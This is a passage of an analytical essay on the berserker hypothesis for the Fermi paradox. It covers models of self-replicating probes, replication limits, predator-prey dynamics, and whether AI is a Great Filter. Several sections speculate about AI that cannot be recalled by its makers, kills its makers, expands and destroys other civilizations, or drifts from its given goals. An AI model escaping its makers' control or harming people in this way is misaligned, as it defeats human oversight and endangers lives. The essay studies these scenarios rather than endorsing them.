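Robin Hanson's objection applies even to a network without rivals. He finds it hard to see why probes sent to destroy other life would not also colonize the systems they visited, if colonizing took little effort. Colonies would give them more probes and leave fewer resources for anybody else. They would not risk retaliation if they could conceal where they came from. Hanson allows that a small colony in the asteroid belt might be hard to detect, but nobody has rebuilt most of the belt or taken Jupiter apart, and the nearby stars look natural. Searches for waste heat from stars enclosed by energy collectors have confirmed none, although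 Lane notes that astronomers recently identified seven candidates.

The makers might, however, forbid their machines to increase in number. Fearful makers would have good reason to, since a growing population of armed machines could turn on them, and a visible one would warn its victims. Non-exclusiveness is not much of a problem here, because a single maker could impose this rule on all its machines.

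Hanson later described how such a rule might work. In *UFOs*, on Overcoming Bias, he imagines an old civilization whose strong central government bans any large visible change to the Galaxy, perhaps to protect nature or its own control. He claimed only that the story was "not crazy", not that it was true. His aliens are reluctant to kill and hope that humans will adopt the rule voluntarily. A berserker network would use force instead of persuasion, but it would still have to police its own members as strictly as it policed newcomers.

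Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, proposes building the limit into the machines with a counter modeled on telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten each time a cell divides. Each machine's memory ends in a tail of blank cells. Before making a copy, the machine physically removes one blank cell, and the copy inherits the shortened tail. When no blank cells remain, copying stops. If every machine makes two copies per round and keeps working, 24 rounds produce hundreds of billions of probes, enough to fill the Galaxy.

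Ellery also warns that making two copies per round requires a second counter, and if that counter fails, the machine may copy itself without limit, much as a cancer cell does. One such failure among hundreds of billions of machines would start a lineage that outgrew all the others.

A fixed limit also suits explorers better than sentries, because explorers can stop copying once they fill the Galaxy, while sentries have to be replaced as they wear out. If a probe lasted a million years, each post would need about 2,300 replacements to cover the period since oxygen began to build up on Earth. A tail long enough for that would also allow explosive growth if a probe ever made two copies instead of one. The makers would need a rule that each probe replaces only what is lost, and every copy would have to keep following it.

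Copying errors might limit the probes' growth without any rule. In Kowald's simplest model, each generation works 5 percent less well than the one before, and copying fails once performance falls to a tenth of the original. With stars 5 light-years apart, the probes never get more than 225 light-years from home. That would keep the fleet small, but covering just the area of the Galaxy's disk would take roughly 50,000 such fleets. The hypothesis would then lose its main advantage, which is that it needs only one paranoid species.

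### When probes eat probes

Predators could also keep the population down, whether they arose through copying errors or, as Sagan and Newman suggested in 1983, some civilization built them to hunt self-replicating probes. The models of this idea start from the Lotka–Volterra equations. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, then

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

The prey multiply at rate α and lose members whenever they meet predators. The predators multiply by eating prey and die off at rate γ without them. The two populations rise and fall in cycles.

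In the 2019 study *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Interstellar Probes*, the astrophysicist Duncan Forgan applied equations of this type to a network of stars in the part of the Galaxy best suited to life, with probes moving between systems. Because the populations rise and fall in cycles, Earth might happen to be in a quiet place at a quiet time, and a model of a single system can't be used to estimate how likely that is. In Forgan's model, the prey probes persisted in large numbers across the network. The parameters are guesses, and a researcher interviewed for Cosmos' *Are self-replicating extraterrestrial spy probes eating each other?* called them "unlikely to be ever measurable experimentally."

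Yifan Chen, Jiayi Ni and Yen Chin Ong thought that Forgan had left something out. A fox can't live on grass, but a mutant probe that eats other probes would probably still be able to mine asteroids. In *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, they therefore gave the predators their own source of growth, A, along with a small rate B at which ordinary probes turn into predators:

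dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

If A is greater than γ, the predators multiply even without prey, and the cycles disappear. The equations then have no steady state in which both kinds survive. The original probes die out, while the predators keep growing about as fast as the originals would have alone. Later mutations would presumably produce new predators that replaced the old ones.

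If the predators can live only on other probes, so that A is zero, the populations instead cycle or settle at a steady level. Chen, Ni and Ong warn designers of exploring probes against safeguards that might lead to this, because explorers are supposed to spread. A designer who wanted a small, inconspicuous fleet might prefer this outcome, but would be relying on the predators never regaining the ability to mine.

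Neither model contains civilizations or deadlines, so neither can show whether berserkers would catch a young species in time. The equations would also be hard to apply to berserkers. A predator multiplies by eating its prey, but a berserker could mine from an asteroid anything it could get from a dead civilization, so it would not starve if it ran out of victims.

Hunters would not reliably keep a fleet small in these models. In Chen, Ni and Ong's model, the probes that reproduce best take over, and nothing in that process favors instructions to stay hidden, stop growing or wait for radio. Ellery argues that error-correcting codes can prevent the mutations that would produce such probes. If so, a fleet could in principle limit its growth and follow its instructions, but the codes would have to work in hundreds of billions of machines for billions of years, because a single line of probes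 that multiplied freely could end up visibly mining the Galaxy.

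## What the argument means for expansion driven by AI

Saberhagen's machines outlived their builders, and real berserkers would need to be able to do the same. Each would need to find raw material, repair itself, recognize a target and decide when to attack, all without outside instructions. Even if its builders were still alive, a berserker 100 light-years away would have to wait 200 years for a reply. A berserker is therefore an autonomous AI acting on goals that somebody gave it, perhaps by mistake, a very long time ago.

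Makers who changed their minds might not be able to recall a probe. If it leaves at 99 percent of light speed and an order to stop follows ten years later, the order catches up a thousand years after launch. At a tenth of light speed, the order catches up about eleven years after launch, but the probe and all its copies would still have to obey. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) add in *Eternity in six hours* that the expansion of the universe would let some fast probes escape any pursuit.

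People connect AI with the Great Silence in three ways that are easy to confuse. AI might destroy civilizations before they leave their home planets, which would leave the Galaxy quiet and harmless. It might replace its makers and spread through space, in which case it should be visible. Or it might spread and kill the civilizations it finds, which is the berserker hypothesis.

### AI as the Great Filter

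The Great Filter is Robin Hanson's name for whatever makes it very unlikely that dead matter leads to life that spreads through space. It may lie in the past, for instance at the origin of life, or humanity may not have reached it yet. Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, asked whether AI might be this future filter, and Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, argued that it might.

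Garrett argues that AI advances quickly because it is mainly a problem of computation, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take centuries. Until then, everyone lives on one planet. Rival groups might give AI control of their weapons and end up in a nuclear war, or a superintelligent AI might find its makers a nuisance and release a lethal virus. Garrett concludes that civilizations typically use radio for only 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other terms in the Drake equation, the number of such civilizations in the Galaxy at any time is about 0.01 times that lifetime in years, or one or two.

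The same values imply that a new civilization appears every century, which makes 50 million over the past five billion years. An even chance that none of them left behind machines that spread requires each one's chance of doing so to be no higher than about 1 in 70 million. A nuclear war might keep the chance that low if it destroyed the computers too, but an AI that killed its makers with a virus would still exist afterwards. Garrett grants that a civilization of machines would be especially well suited to space travel and suggests that the calamity may destroy both the machines and their makers. But Garrett's main evidence is that nobody has seen any such machines, which doesn't explain what stops them.

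Lewis (2015), in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, makes this difficulty a general objection and credits Katja Grace with a fuller treatment. An AI that kills its makers and then expands has not prevented expansion. If civilizations like ours often produced such AIs, one of them should have arrived or become visible by now. The silence therefore suggests that few civilizations get as far as ours, but we can infer little from it about what AI does to those that do. As Lewis points out, this doesn't make AI safe. A planet might have one chance in a googol (a 1 followed by 100 zeros) of producing intelligent life, which might then have only one chance in ten of surviving the arrival of advanced AI. The sky would look just as empty if its chance of surviving were nine in ten.

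The economist James Miller, in *When two existential risks are better than one*, treats an AI that expands and a Great Filter still ahead of us as dangers of which humanity faces at most one. If we are likely to build such an AI, the filter is probably behind us, and if the filter is still ahead, something will probably stop us before an AI can expand. Convincing evidence for both dangers might therefore be better news than convincing evidence for only one, because each makes the other less likely.

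The objection assumes that an AI could expand, would want to, and would be noticed. It seems to leave the two options in the title of an online post, *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*. A commenter on the post questions how sure anyone can be that expansion is easy. If there is a Great Filter, something surprising happens somewhere, so even an unlikely idea, such as a basic mistake in astrophysics, deserves consideration.

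An AI might also not want to expand. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) describes Sergey Popov's proposal that civilizations will hand their largest decisions to AI, which will see no point in a galactic empire if the motives for it are prestige and romance. This might be true of many AIs, but the proposal is open to the objection of non-exclusiveness, because a single AI with other goals would be enough to fill the Galaxy.

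The expansion may also be under way but not yet visible from Earth. If an AI set out from a billion light-years away at 99 percent of light speed, its light would reach Earth only about ten million years before the AI did, ignoring the expansion of space. At half the speed of light, the gap would be a billion years. *The Search for Technosignatures* describes models by Jay Olson in which expanding civilizations form huge spherical bubbles, typically about a billion light-years from us. Hanson and three colleagues developed a related model in 2021, in which "grabby" civilizations expand and visibly change whatever they occupy. In that model, we would see an empty sky because observers like us can arise only where no such civilization has yet arrived. Kipping notes that the model relies on a disputed theory in which evolution must pass through several very unlikely steps.

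These replies make the silence weaker evidence about distant AIs than about nearby ones. They don't support Garrett's argument much, because if AIs commonly arose in our own Galaxy and expanded, they would have had time to get here.

### Quiet expansion

Ivliev accepts that some AIs would expand but thinks they would do it quietly. He considers the important threshold to be "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", when AI can run and extend a civilization's industry and computing away from its home planet. That requires AI that can plan for the long term, robots that can build and repair, the use of local materials, factories for critical parts, computers that last for centuries, and probes with a fair chance of reaching another star. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from this threshold, and cites SpaceX's plan for up to a million orbital data-center satellites as a sign that companies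 are already working on the necessary technology.

Beyond the threshold, expansion takes few resources. A 10-kilogram probe moving at a hundredth of light speed carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, roughly what a square kilometer of solar collectors in space could gather in a few hours. Launching one a year for 10,000 years would supply a probe for each of the roughly 10,000 target systems within 100 light-years. If each probe built two or three more on arrival, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

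To show why a rational civilization would bother, Ivliev compares the cost with the value of a backup. Let V be the value that a civilization places on its own survival, p the chance per billion years of a disaster that would end it if it stayed in one place, and c the cost of the probes as a share of its energy budget. The probes are worthwhile if

pV > c

Since c is tiny, almost any concern for survival is enough to satisfy the inequality. However, the inequality omits the harm the probes might do. If q is the chance that they get out of control and D is the damage that would follow, the condition becomes pV > c + qD. A civilization that took Sagan and Newman's warning seriously could therefore care about its survival and still decide not to send probes.

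Ivliev responds to that warning by proposing limits on replication. Probes could repair themselves, scavenge, and make some of their own parts, but not copy themselves completely, and each outpost would have audits and a way to shut it down. The probes would also be small, stay mostly dormant and use little energy, so a search for waste heat would miss them. Ivliev recommends looking for small inactive objects on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits.

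Ivliev concludes that no old, stable civilization within reach of the solar system ever crossed the threshold, because some of those that did would have sent probes. Two parts of this argument are in tension, since the harder the probes are to see, the less it means that nobody has seen one. Ivliev also rejects the idea that every civilization would refuse to expand, because that would require too much agreement. But just as much agreement would be needed for every civilization that did expand to keep its replication under control.

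This argument modestly supports one of the berserker hypothesis's most difficult requirements, that the probes stay hidden. Ivliev gives reasons why a sensible AI might build a small, dormant fleet for peaceful purposes, and nothing in the argument implies that the fleet would be hostile. But an astronomer who found one of these probes dormant on the Moon could not easily tell whether it was an archive or a weapon.

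### Probes from other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg worked out what it would take to send probes to other galaxies. Their replicator weighs 30 grams, including its AI and robotic arms. The whole probe weighs 15 tons, including a fusion rocket to slow it down on arrival. They imagine taking apart Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors. Six hours of the swarm's output would launch two probes at 80 percent of light speed toward each of about 760 million galaxies. With a 500-ton replicator, the same project would take 11,400 years, which is still very short on a cosmic timescale.

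Webb's figure of more than a million source galaxies is for probes launched a billion years ago. If the probes set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light, the figure is about 2.6 million. If they set out five billion years ago at 99 percent of light speed, it is 388 million.

A larger pool of civilizations makes it more likely that at least one built berserkers. Armstrong and Sandberg nevertheless think their model counts against "deadly probes." If putting probes everywhere takes so few resources, berserkers should have overlooked very few young civilizations, and those few should be in remote or peculiar places. Earth is not in such a place. Like the objection from Earth's long history of life, this argument counts against probes that kill on sight but much less against a network that waits until a civilization is close to a launch.

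The model also shows how killing could begin without hostility. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilization with no use for other galaxies might still occupy them so that nobody else could use their resources against it. It would leave unobtrusive "police probes" there to prevent unauthorized changes. An AI with an ordinary goal would have the same reason to do this, and its probes would be berserkers if they destroyed newcomers.

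Such police might also be more reliable than berserkers that spread from star to star. The makers would send probes directly to each galaxy, and those probes would send copies directly to its stars. The probe at nearly every star would then be only two or three generations of copying from the original, leaving fewer chances for its instructions to drift. Armstrong and Sandberg think this makes central control easier.

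Kipping's threshold for filling half the universe comes from a model in which every galaxy has the same chance per unit of time, λ, of producing an "infection", meaning something that spreads and stops the regions it enters from producing observers like us. Each infection expands as a sphere at speed u. The fraction of galaxies infected by time t is

f(t) = 1 − exp[−λ(t − s) − (4π/3)nλ ∫ R(t, t′)³ dt′]

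Here s is the time at which launches first become possible, n is the number of galaxies per unit volume, and the integral runs over launch times t′ from s to t. R(t, t′) is how far an infection launched at t′ has spread by time t, allowing for the expansion of the universe. The first term in the brackets is for infections that begin in the galaxy itself, and the second is for infections that began elsewhere, close enough and early enough to have reached it.

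Kipping tried two probe speeds, a tenth of light speed and almost light speed, and two starting times. The earlier start, 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, allows as much time for evolution as it took on Earth. The later start, 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, allows the same time but counts it from when rocky planets are known to have existed, based on those orbiting Kepler-444, a star about 11 billion years old. With slow probes and the late start, half the universe is infected by now if one galaxy in 240,000 has ever launched an infection. With fast probes and the early start, one in a billion is enough. Ten times as many launches would raise the infected share from half to 99.9 percent.

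Earth's survival does not by itself show that such launches almost never happen, because only civilizations that escaped infection can consider the question. Kipping shows that the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule that gives more weight to theories under which more observers exist, even favors infections. If civilizations arise in proportion to λ, the number that escape infection is proportional to λe^(−kλ), where k stands for everything else in the equation. That number is highest when 63 percent of the universe is infected. If launches were less common, fewer civilizations would arise in the first place, and if they were more common, fewer would survive. Kipping stresses that there is no settled theory of how to reason from one's own existence.

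The limits apply well to life-triggered probes and to AIs that use up every planet they reach, but less well to technology-triggered probes, which let observers evolve and look at the sky for perhaps a century before killing them.

### Hide, hold back or run

If berserkers might exist, a young civilization could try to hide. Hanson (1996), in *low profile*, pointed out that anybody can break a silence that benefits everybody, so keeping quiet might require strong central policing. Silence also comes too late for a planet that has already broadcast. Some people might leave instead, traveling fast, sending no readable signals home and changing course so their trail would not lead straight to them.

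A civilization could also decline to build replicators. Sagan and Newman expected advanced species to do so, partly because they thought only species that had outgrown territorial aggression would survive their own weapons. That is a lot to expect of every species, but one civilization can adopt the policy on its own. Doing so would prevent its own machines from becoming berserkers and avoid provoking a network that attacks only when a launch is near. It would not protect the civilization against probes that respond to radio, and it would leave the civilization in one place when they arrived.

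Hanson preferred to expand as aggressively as possible. A civilization might stay hidden until its technology stopped improving and then put its whole economy into what he called "running for it", sending out between 10 billion and 100 quintillion probes before its enemies arrived. Or it could run from the start and avoid having to police itself. By the time anyone destroyed a system, the colonists would already have turned it into a billion probes or more, and an economy that size might let some of their descendants catch up with their enemies' technology. Attackers would also have to worry that an apparent newcomer might be a trap. Hanson called the conclusion an intuition and wanted somebody to test it with a simulation.

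Escaping the berserkers depends heavily on how quickly the probes can copy themselves. Going from one probe to a billion takes 30 doublings. Hanson allows a few years for this, which means doubling every month or two. A probe design that Robert Freitas published in 1980 would take 500 years to copy itself, so 30 doublings would take 15,000 years. Armstrong and Sandberg use that design as a cautious upper limit on size. A berserker from a nearby star could arrive within decades. If one were already in the asteroid belt, even Hanson's schedule might be too slow, and if the berserkers had probes in every system, anyone fleeing would meet them wherever they went.

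Hanson also counts the success of a civilization's machine descendants as the civilization's own. That is reasonable only if the machines keep the goals their makers gave them, and a civilization racing to launch before an attack would have little time to check that they will. Even a fleet that worked perfectly would alarm anyone in its path because, as Armstrong and Sandberg observe, a "reasonable defensive measure" looks like an aggressive attack to the other side.
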